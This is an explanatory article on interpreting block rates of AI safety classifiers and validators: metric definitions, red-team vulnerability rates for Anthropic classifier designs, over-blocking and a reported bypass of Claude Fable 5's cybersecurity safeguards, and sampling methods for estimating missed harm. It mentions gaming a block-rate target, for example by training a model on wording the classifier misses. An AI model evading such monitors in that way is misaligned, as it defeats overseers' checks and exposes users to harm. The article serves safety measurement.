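Dividing blocked requests by all requests gives a block rate whose denominator includes failed requests. With 10,000 requests, 400 errors and 480 blocks, the rate is 4.8% of all requests, or 5% of the 9,600 that ended without an error. Overload lowers the first figure even if the content hasn't changed. Adding errors to rejections would count each rejected request twice, because the library records it under both.

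These metrics can't replace the log. The block count distinguishes only input blocks from output blocks and doesn't include the category, score or policy version. NVIDIA's *Metrics for Guardrails* advises against adding user or request identifiers as labels, because a monitoring system has to keep a separate series of numbers for every combination of labels. The request metrics also don't count checks that the application skipped.

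The metrics can also be missing without warning. They are experimental and work only with IORails, an optional engine that the developer has to switch on. The application must also set up a component called a MeterProvider to collect the numbers, or the software discards them. An empty chart of blocked requests may therefore mean that the metrics aren't being collected.

Other services define their totals differently. Amazon counts how often its Bedrock guardrails are called and how often they intervene. But according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*, throttled requests, which are rejected because a customer has sent too many, count as neither calls nor errors. During a busy hour, an application that fails open could therefore send out many unchecked responses while the guardrail's error rate stayed at zero.

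The shop should set alerts for a fall in blocks as well as a rise, and for any change in the share of responses with a completed check. It can also send a known harmful test message through each route every hour and confirm that the guard flags it and that the result appears in the log. The test messages need their own label so that the shop can exclude them from the block rate.

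## What a block rate shows and what it does not

Operators like to report the block rate because they can calculate it from the log without labelled data. But the rate depends on three quantities that the log doesn't contain, so it can't by itself prove that a validator catches a lot of harm or that there is little harm to catch, though people tend to read high and low rates that way.

### One observed number, three unknowns

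Every block stops either a harmful response or an acceptable one that the validator flagged by mistake. If every flag leads to a block,

block rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

In the shadow deployment, the shop used this sum to predict the number of flags from rates it had already measured. Working backwards from the number of flags to the rates is harder, because many combinations of prevalence, recall and false-positive rate give the same total. Suppose a service generates 1,000,000 responses a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. The table compares two validators and a program that blocks responses at random.

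| | Validator A | Validator B | Random blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% | 0.19% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| Harmful responses blocked | 900 | 500 | 2 |
| Acceptable responses blocked | 999 | 1,399 | 1,897 |
| Total blocked | 1,899 | 1,899 | 1,899 |
| Harmful responses passed | 100 | 500 | 998 |

All three have a block rate of 0.19%. Validator B lets through five times as many harmful responses as validator A, and the random program lets through nearly all of them, but a chart of daily blocks would look the same for each.

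When harm is this rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can offset a large change in recall. If validator A's recall fell from 90% to 45%, it would block 450 fewer harmful responses. If its false-positive rate also rose from 0.1% to 0.145%, it would block 450 more harmless ones, and the total number of blocked responses would stay the same.

The block rate does set two limits. False alarms can't outnumber blocks, so a block rate of 0.19% means that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.19%. Correct blocks can't outnumber blocks either, which gives

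recall ≤ block rate / prevalence

If 1% of responses were harmful, a validator with a block rate of 0.19% would have a recall of at most 19%. To use this limit, the operator has to estimate what share of responses are harmful, which requires reading some of the responses that passed.

### Responses, requests and sessions

A block rate of 0.25% per response can also be a block rate of nearly 5% per session. If a session has 20 responses and blocks are independent, the probability of at least one block is

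1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

But blocks are rarely independent. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a flagged turn left in the conversation can trigger more flags, and resending the same request to the same model usually fails too. The more a given number of blocks cluster, the fewer sessions they affect. The table shows 2,500 blocks among 1,000,000 responses, divided into 50,000 sessions of 20.

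| How the blocks fall | Sessions affected | Block rate per session |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 2,440 | 4.9% |
| Five in each affected session | 500 | 1% |
| Every response in each affected session | 125 | 0.25% |

A per-session figure therefore can't be converted to a per-response figure without the length of the sessions and the number of blocks in each.

The count is even more ambiguous when a flag switches the conversation to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests that allow fallback go straight to that model for about an hour. Suppose a classifier flags the sixth request in a session of 20 and the user finishes within the hour. The classifier flagged only one of the 20 requests, or 5%, but the user got 15 of the 20 responses, or 75%, from the weaker model.

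Input checks need their own block rate. For these checks, prevalence is the share of requests that are harmful, and the model would have refused many of those requests anyway. Blocking a thousand requests may therefore prevent far fewer than a thousand harmful responses. If a published rate combines input and output blocks, only someone with access to the log can separate them.

### What can move the rate

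The block rate can rise or fall for many reasons. The fields in the log record described earlier are enough to distinguish most of them.

| Cause | Effect on the block rate | What to compare in the log |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | Rises | Blocks per session and per category, since a few sessions may account for the rise |
| New users or new uses | Rises or falls | The rate for each route |
| A new answering model | Rises or falls | The rate for each `model`, beside its share of refusals |
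| A new policy | Rises or falls | `policy_version` and `category` |
| A new threshold | Rises or falls | The scores of all responses, which a new threshold leaves unchanged |
| A new classifier | Rises or falls | `validator_version`, and both versions' verdicts on the same text |
| Retries | Usually rises | First attempts alone, where `retry` is 0 |
| An outage | Falls if the application fails open, rises if it fails closed and counts those responses as blocks | `error` and `skip_reason` |

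A drop in an output validator's block rate after a switch to a new answering model can be good or bad. The rate falls if the new model writes fewer harmful responses, because the validator has less to block. It also falls if the new model phrases harmful answers in a way that the classifier doesn't recognise.

A change in the mix of traffic can change the overall block rate even when the rate for each route stays the same. Suppose a service blocks 0.1% of responses in its web chat and 1% of those it sends to outside developers. If developers account for 10% of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. If their share grows to 30%, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%. The overall rate almost doubles even though the validator treats each group as before.

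Developers can also cause blocks with their own prompts and schemas. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for a model's hidden reasoning, and its documentation lists a JSON field for reasoning among the common triggers. Adding such a field often improves accuracy, but it could also raise the block rate even if users' requests stay the same. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead, or reading the summarised reasoning that its API returns separately. These refusals have their own category, `reasoning_extraction`, so breaking down the block rate by category would show the cause.

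Users can see more refusals even when the classifier flags the same share of requests. For example, if the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic's API returns the original refusal instead of a second model's answer.

When the classifier and the responses it checks change at the same time, the operator can run both versions of the classifier on stored responses from before and after the change. If the old version blocks 0.19% of last week's responses and 0.20% of this week's, while the new version blocks 0.35% of both, the new classifier caused almost all of the rise. This comparison doesn't show whether the additional blocks are correct.

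### Refusal rates and red-team results

Cunningham and colleagues measured both refusals and resistance to attack for the four systems whose compute use was described earlier. Their main measure of resistance was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per thousand queries. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

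| System | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Of the four systems, the oldest refused the most traffic and had the highest rate of serious vulnerabilities. The production system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, though it refused more traffic than the two designs before it. Ranking the systems by how much they refused, in either direction, would therefore give the wrong order of resistance.

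The evidence that the production system is the most resistant is weaker than it looks in the table, because Cunningham and colleagues counted only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the two-stage cascade's rate, that many queries would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding at most one. At the oldest system's rate, that chance would still be about 12%. These estimates treat each query as an independent attempt, which is a generous assumption because red-teamers build on their earlier failures.

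The systems in the four tests also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers replaced half the questions before testing the last two systems. They counted only queries from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. That rule could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers. The refusal rates come from different periods, and the share of harmful requests in live traffic may have changed between them.

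The paper gives two refusal rates for the previous generation of classifiers, 0.38% and 0.073%, which measure different things. Sharma and colleagues ran a model with and without classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, and the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, this increase was not statistically significant. Those classifiers covered chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the design, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused 0.073% of live queries.

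The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The production system's 0.05% is 87% lower than 0.38% and about 32% lower than 0.073%. The second comparison is fairer because one team built both systems for the same kinds of harm and counted queries for both.

An earlier result from Sharma and colleagues also shows that a higher block rate does not necessarily mean better protection. Their prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version refused about 1.74%, yet fewer of the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against it. The improved version may have done better partly because the red-teamers had developed their attacks against the prototype and could not adapt them to the new version. Still, the prototype's extra refusals evidently added little protection against those attacks.

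### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, requests flagged by its safety classifiers fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal. Because the classifiers examine requests as well as outputs, this figure is not a rate of harmful responses.

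Independent evaluators found much higher rates on their own tests, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes.

| Traffic | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, by session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' general index, by task | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, by task | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

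The units differ, but the spread is mainly due to the subject matter. An average over all traffic can therefore hide a severe effect on a small group. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Users soon complained about over-blocking. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that its author asked "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions sessions that stopped mid-task. These reports are good evidence that false positives occurred, but they can't show how common false positives were.

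Two changes in June affected what a count of fallbacks would measure. Anthropic had planned to reduce the quality of answers about developing advanced language models without telling the user. After protests, it replaced this with a visible fallback, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026). A user counting fallbacks would have seen more of them even if the classifier had flagged the same requests. Anthropic explained that users can probe visible safeguards, while hidden ones can have narrower targets, so the change could also have altered which requests were flagged. The company was also refining the classifiers, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it did so.

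The second change followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Here more blocking did improve protection against one technique, though the benefit may be small because Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

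Many of Fable 5's blocks on harmless requests were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones pass, and it calls this a safety margin. In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which both attackers and defenders do. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as part of the safety margin. It counts blocks on benign work, such as debugging, as false positives.

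The precision of such a system depends on whether reviewers count blocks of low-risk dual use as correct. Suppose that 1,000 blocks consist of 350 from the first two groups, 350 from low-risk dual use and 300 from benign work. Precision is 35% if only the first two groups count as correct and 70% if low-risk dual use counts too. A published false-positive rate is hard to interpret without a definition of a correct block.

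In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. The reduction applies only to biology, so if biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 42%.

An 85% drop in blocks doesn't by itself mean the classifier became less safe. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100 requests, including 10 that Anthropic wants to block. The new one blocks 15, which could include all 10. But if 20 of the original blocks had been correct, the new classifier would miss at least 5 of them. The first case is more plausible because the old classifier blocked nearly all biology questions, most of which were probably harmless. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish a miss rate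 for either version.

Several tests could show whether safety changed:

- Run both classifiers on the same labelled requests and responses, and compare their miss rates for harmful and dual-use content separately.
- Give red-teamers equal time against each version.
- Have biologists read a random sample of exchanges that the old classifier blocked and the new one allows.

The last test is efficient because any harm the update newly allows must be in that group. If biologists read 300 of those exchanges and found none that Anthropic wants to block, the true share could still be as high as about 1%.

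A second detector can also find harm that the first one misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% figure measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

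Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cybersecurity abilities. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version, says that safeguards still reroute many biology and cybersecurity queries. A higher block rate than another model's may therefore reflect a decision about acceptable risk, so it does not show which model has the better classifier.

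### What operators can learn from it

The block rate is a good alarm because it is available within minutes. If the 1,000,000 responses in the first example arrive evenly over a day, validator A blocks about 79 an hour. Chance alone would almost never bring the hourly count below 50. An hour with no blocks almost certainly means that the validator has stopped working, that the application is not acting on its verdicts or that the log has stopped recording them. Real traffic varies over the day, so the operator should compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.

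A sudden change in the block rate right after a release is worth investigating. Block rates are a less reliable warning when the change is slow. If attackers gradually learn to avoid a classifier, its block rate may fall slightly each week, which could look like users are behaving better.

The number of blocks also sets an upper limit on wrongly blocked responses. With 1,899 blocks, validators A and B can have withheld at most 1,899 acceptable responses from users. If each block leads to a complaint or a case for an employee, the operator can plan staffing from this number without knowing which blocks were correct. Breaking the count down by subject and customer shows which users the blocks affect. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

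Reviewing a random sample of blocked responses estimates precision. In a sample of 200 from each validator, reviewers would expect to find about 95 harmful responses for validator A and 53 for validator B. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the samples would distinguish the two validators although their block rates are identical. Multiplying precision by the number of blocks gives the number of correct blocks, about 900 for validator A.

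Precision does not determine recall, however. Those 900 correct blocks could be 90% of 1,000 harmful responses or 10% of 9,000. Raising the threshold for blocking can improve precision while more harmful responses get through, because it usually removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct blocks.

### When the rate becomes a target

A team that has to meet a block-rate target can usually do so without making the system safer. Suppose that a manager tells the shop to block fewer than 3% of responses. At its current threshold of 0.5, the guard blocks 6.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces this to

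0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2.2%

The shop meets the target, but the guard now misses 40% of harmful responses instead of 20%. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the shop is worse off, as the earlier comparison of thresholds showed.

The team could also meet the target by changing what it counts. It could record blocks as redactions or fallbacks, stop checking a route that produces many flags, or enlarge the denominator with routine messages that never trigger a flag. If it trained the answering model to avoid blocks, the block rate would fall whether the model learned to write safer responses or learned wording that the classifier misses.

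Rewarding a high number of blocks encourages overblocking. Lowering the classifier's threshold produces more blocks, but when harm is rare, most of the added blocks are false alarms. Each blocked retry also adds to the count, so a total of "a million threats blocked" could include repeated attempts by a few thousand people to reword the same harmless question.

A fixed limit on live blocks is especially risky during an attack. If the number of harmful responses in the first example rose from 1,000 to 10,000, validator A would block 9,000 harmful responses and 990 acceptable ones. Its block rate would rise from 0.19% to about 1% because it was blocking more harmful responses, as intended. A team with a limit of 0.2% would have to loosen the validator when its users most needed protection.

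A safer approach is to limit false alarms on a fixed set of harmless requests and measure resistance to attack separately. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on two public datasets below set limits. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their oldest system and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, then tested both with red-teamers. Despite this shared limit, the oldest system refused 0.073% of queries in live use and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. A team that uses this approach still needs to measure how often its system wrongly refuses its own users' requests.

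## Estimating the harm that gets through

To find out how much harm a validator misses, a team has to read responses that passed, because blocked responses alone are enough to estimate the validator's precision but not its recall.

Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Facebook (2021) reported that its own systems, rather than users, had first found over 97% of the hate speech it removed, but acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, leaked documents contained an internal estimate that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed such claims. Both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hate speech.

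Meta's main measure is now the share of content views that show a violation. As its *Prevalence* explains, reviewers label a sample of what people saw, so the measure reflects violations that enforcement missed or caught too late. For an assistant, the equivalent is the share of responses reaching users that are harmful. Combining that share with the precision of the blocks gives the validator's recall.

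In the earlier example of 1,000,000 responses a day, validator A blocks 900 harmful responses and passes 100, while validator B blocks 500 and passes 500. A team can estimate how many harmful responses were blocked by reviewing a sample of blocked responses, and how many got through by reviewing a sample of passed ones. The second sample should include responses that skipped the validator. Reviewers shouldn't see the validator's scores, because the scores could influence their judgment.

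### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen passed responses and find no harm. If 0.3% of passed responses were harmful, the probability of this result would be

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A sample of 1,000 with no harmful outputs is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.3%. This is the same 3/n limit used earlier for guards with no errors in a test. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3.

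| Responses read, with no harm found | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful responses per million passed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If validator A's operator found no harmful responses in a sample of 1,000 passed responses, then with 900 correct blocks the operator could conclude only that recall was at least 900 / (900 + 3,000) ≈ 23%. Showing that recall was at least 90% would require a sample of about 30,000 with no harmful responses, which would take 500 hours to read at one minute per response. Small samples also do little to distinguish the two validators, because a sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful responses 90% of the time for validator A and 61% of the time for validator B.

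The same arithmetic applies to safety tests before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt benchmark without a failure. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise all the harm they read. If they recognised only 80% of it, the limit after 1,000 clean responses would rise from 0.3% to about 0.375%.

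### Sampling more heavily where scores are high

Most passed responses have very low scores, and few of those are harmful. A team can save effort by reading a larger share of the responses that scored just below the threshold. It must then correct for the uneven sampling by counting each harmful response it finds as 1/p, where p is that response's probability of being in the sample.

Suppose that 20,000 of the roughly 998,000 responses that validator B passes have fairly high scores, and that this group contains 400 of the 500 harmful ones. Reviewers read 10,000 responses in total:

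| Score | Passed | Read | Harmful found | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly high | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Low | 978,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 122 | 122 |

An estimated 522 harmful responses got through, or 0.052% of those that passed. Without the weights, 41 harmful responses in 10,000 would give a rate of 0.41%, about eight times too high.

The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is about 125 responses for this design and about 223 for a uniform sample of 10,000. A uniform sample would need about 32,000 responses to match this design's precision.

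Even with weighting, the low-scoring group makes the total hard to estimate. Each harmful response there counts as 122, so the 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 350 to 1,100. Leaving the group out would narrow the interval but omit the harm that the classifier is worst at recognising.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system samples items with probability proportional to their views times their risk score. A small constant added to the score lets items that score near zero enter the sample. In three policy areas, using the score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. A team sampling an assistant's responses could leave out views, because each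 response usually has one reader.

In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. When Dobi and colleagues relied on the score more heavily by raising it to the fourth power, the sample contained far more violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items had enormous weights. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but didn't bias the estimate, so with an outdated classifier, more labels are needed for the same precision.

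### Using a model to label the sample

Pinterest has a language model label the sampled items, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone, but the model's mistakes become part of the estimate. Dobi and colleagues warn that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% inflates the result by about 90%. In 1,000,000 items, it correctly labels 900 as violations and wrongly labels another 999, for a measured prevalence of 0.19%. These numbers are the same as validator A's. A labeller is also a classifier, so its raw count has the same problem as a block rate.

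When harm is rare, false positives distort the prevalence estimate much more than misses do. A labeller that missed half of all harm and had no false positives would understate prevalence by half, however rare the harm was. But the relative error from false positives grows as harm gets rarer. If the true prevalence were 0.01%, the labeller with 90% recall would give an estimate of 0.11%, about eleven times the true figure.

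Weighted sampling can magnify these errors. In validator B's sample, the same labeller would raise about eight false alarms among the 8,000 low-scoring responses. Each of those responses represents 122, so the false alarms would add nearly 1,000 to the estimated number of harmful responses. People can correct for this by reading everything the labeller flags, which would be about 47 of the 10,000 responses. They also need to read some of the responses it didn't flag, to estimate how many harmful ones it misses.

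*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used this design while counting Texas road crashes in which a police officer had recorded a pregnancy. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of about five million police reports. To find out what the search had missed, Rafe and Das had a model read a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports. The model marked 45 as positive, and people read 42 of these and confirmed only 14. Scaling this result up to the whole collection gave an estimate of about 148 missed cases and a recall of 97.3% for the search. Accepting the model's labels without checking them would have made the estimate of missed cases about three times as high.

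People also read 1,446 of the rejected reports to check whether the model had missed any pregnancies, concentrating on those it had come closest to accepting. They found none, although they couldn't tell whether one report described a pregnancy.

### Correcting the block rate for known errors

A team that knows its validator's error rates can estimate prevalence from the block rate. Let b be the block rate, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. If every flag leads to a block, the earlier formula for the block rate rearranges in three steps:

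b = p × r + (1 − p) × f

b − f = p × (r − f)

p = (b − f) / (r − f)

The last line is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the blocks that would occur if nothing were harmful, then scales up the rest to account for misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade answers, provided r and f differ. If they are equal, as they are for a program that blocks at random, the denominator is zero.

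For a block rate of 0.19%, the formula gives:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Implied prevalence | Harmful responses passed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.100% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.14% | 0.056% | 56 |
| 90% | 0.19% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.180% | 902 |
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.100% | 501 |

At 90% recall, a rise of 0.04 percentage points in the false-positive rate almost halves the implied prevalence. Few teams know that rate so precisely. If a team checks 10,000 acceptable responses and the validator flags 10, the measured rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.184%. Across that interval, the implied prevalence ranges from about 0.16% down to 0.007%. By comparison, if the pre-deployment test measured recall as 90%, give or take 5 points, that uncertainty alone would make the implied prevalence range only from 0.095% to 0.106%.

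Even if a classifier blocks none of 1,000 acceptable responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is more than the whole block rate. Rafe and Das also found no false positives in their validation sample, but their calculation allowed for some that the sample might have missed. They applied the correction only to the reports that the keyword search had flagged, about 78% of which were genuine. Across all five million reports, even a tiny false-positive rate would have produced more false cases than real ones.

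Blocked responses offer a more precise route, because they contain all the false alarms:

p = b × precision / r

The earlier sample of 200 blocks would put validator A's precision at about 47.5%, give or take 7 points. With a recall of 90%, the implied prevalence is 0.10%, and the uncertainty in precision changes that only to between about 0.085% and 0.115%. But this calculation assumes that recall is the same in live traffic as in the test. If recall in live traffic were 50%, prevalence would be 0.18%, and detecting the difference would require sampling passed responses.

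A full confidence interval has to account for the uncertainty in every measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for this and explains how to divide the labelling between positive and negative examples to narrow the interval. The intervals can still be wide. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) corrected for judging errors when they estimated how often models endorsed authoritarian views in open answers to survey questions. Their estimate for DeepSeek V3.2 was 16.7%, with an interval from 7.4% to 35.7%.

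Error rates measured on one answering model may also be wrong for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a Mistral model mark biology answers as right or wrong. The difference r − f was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. The formula divides by this difference, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using one model's error rates for both made the more accurate model look worse. So a team should measure its validator's error rates again whenever it changes the answering model.

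### When the validator flags nothing

If the block rate is zero, the formula becomes −f / (r − f), which is zero or negative for any useful validator. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case for an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent was in commercial use, but the conversations in the study were simulated. An automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human readers confirmed 23 defects in them. No correction could have recovered those defects from the gate's results, because the gate had flagged no conversations.

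The language model judging the conversations detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it recorded a suspected bug in 125, yet the gate passed every conversation. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and the judge's scores had no effect on it. The gate's zero failures were therefore mainly due to a fault in the software around the judge. An operator can check for the same fault by comparing the number of scores above the threshold with the number of flags and blocks.

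Zhang and colleagues also had two people label 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so a single reviewer's count is probably too low.

### Other evidence of missed harm

The team can extend the hourly test message described earlier by planting a larger set of test cases, which are responses it knows to be harmful. It inserts them into the live pipeline where the model's output normally arrives, with a label that keeps them from reaching a user. This test would have exposed the gate that didn't use its judge's output. Even if the pipeline catches all of 100 planted cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

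Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of harm the team thought of. Recall will look too high if the examples are obvious and too low if they were chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult mental health tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Some cases should change every month so that developers can't tune the validator to a fixed set.

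If a second validator checks the same traffic, its overlap with the first gives an estimate of all the harm, provided that people confirm the flags and the two validators' errors are independent:

total harmful = caught by first × caught by second / caught by both

Suppose the first validator catches 900 harmful responses, the second catches 600, and 540 are in both groups. The estimated total number of harmful responses is 900 × 600 / 540 = 1,000, so the first validator's recall is 90%. But validators with similar training data tend to miss the same things. If the overlap were 590, the estimated total would fall to 915 and the first validator's recall would appear to be 98%. Rafe and Das note that this method often fails because the sources aren't independent or some cases are easier to catch than others. The second validator should therefore differ from the first in its design and training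 data, and even then the recall estimate is probably too high.

User reports can reveal a new kind of harm that no test set covers, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Some people don't report content they were looking for, and someone who asked an assistant for ransomware and received it has no reason to report it. Voluntary reports of drug side effects have the same problem, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using them to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

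Incidents, such as an injury or a leaked address, are the most direct evidence that harm occurred. But teams learn about them late and are more likely to hear of harm that is severe or easy to trace to the assistant, so a month without a reported incident is weak evidence that no harm got through. For each incident, the team should find the response in the log and check whether the validator gave it a low score, never ran, or flagged it and nobody acted.

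### A monthly routine

A team can combine these methods in a routine that it repeats each month:

1. Compare the log with an independent count of responses to measure coverage.
2. Read 200 randomly chosen blocked responses to estimate precision.
3. Draw a weighted sample of passed responses from the whole month, with unchecked responses as a separate group. A model can label the sample if people read everything it flags and a random part of the rest.
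4. Have two people judge each of the responses set aside for human review, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Calculate the harm that passed and the validator's recall, with intervals, for each serious category.
6. Send planted cases through every route.
7. Run the second validator on a large random sample of passed responses and read what it flags.
8. Trace user reports and incidents through the log, and add new kinds of harm to the tests.
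9. Relabel a fixed set of old responses to check whether reviewers' standards have changed.

Even expert reviewers can disagree substantially. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's responses about mental health for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Changes in labelling can also look like changes in harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram as 0.06% to 0.07% in one quarter and 0.09% to 0.11% in the next. Meta attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples.

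### Figures to publish beside a block rate

A block rate is much more informative when reported with the results of this routine. A report on one day's traffic for validator B might contain the following figures. The coverage and planted-case results are invented, and the other estimates come from the samples described above.

| Figure | Validator B |
|---|---|
| Block rate, with its unit | 0.19% of responses |
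| Coverage | 99.6% of responses |
| Precision | 26% (20–33%) |
| False-positive rate | 0.14% |
| Harmful share of passed responses | 0.052% (0.035–0.11%) |
| Recall | 49% (30–60%) |
| Planted cases caught | 71 of 100 |

The validator catches a larger share of the planted cases than of the harm in live traffic, which suggests that the planted cases are too easy. The report should give the size of each sample, the policy, the threshold, the versions of the validator and the answering model, and any change in how people label responses. If a sample contains no harm, the report should give the upper limit of the estimated rate instead of zero, as Meta does for violations too rare to estimate precisely.

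Rates per response and per user can differ considerably. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but these messages came from 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A service with many users should publish both rates, along with the estimated number of harmful responses that reached people.

Large platforms already publish some of these figures together. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and gives prevalence as a range for each type of violation. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both services, and Meta attributes the rise to world events. The precision figures would not have shown that rise, because they cover only the content that Meta acted on.
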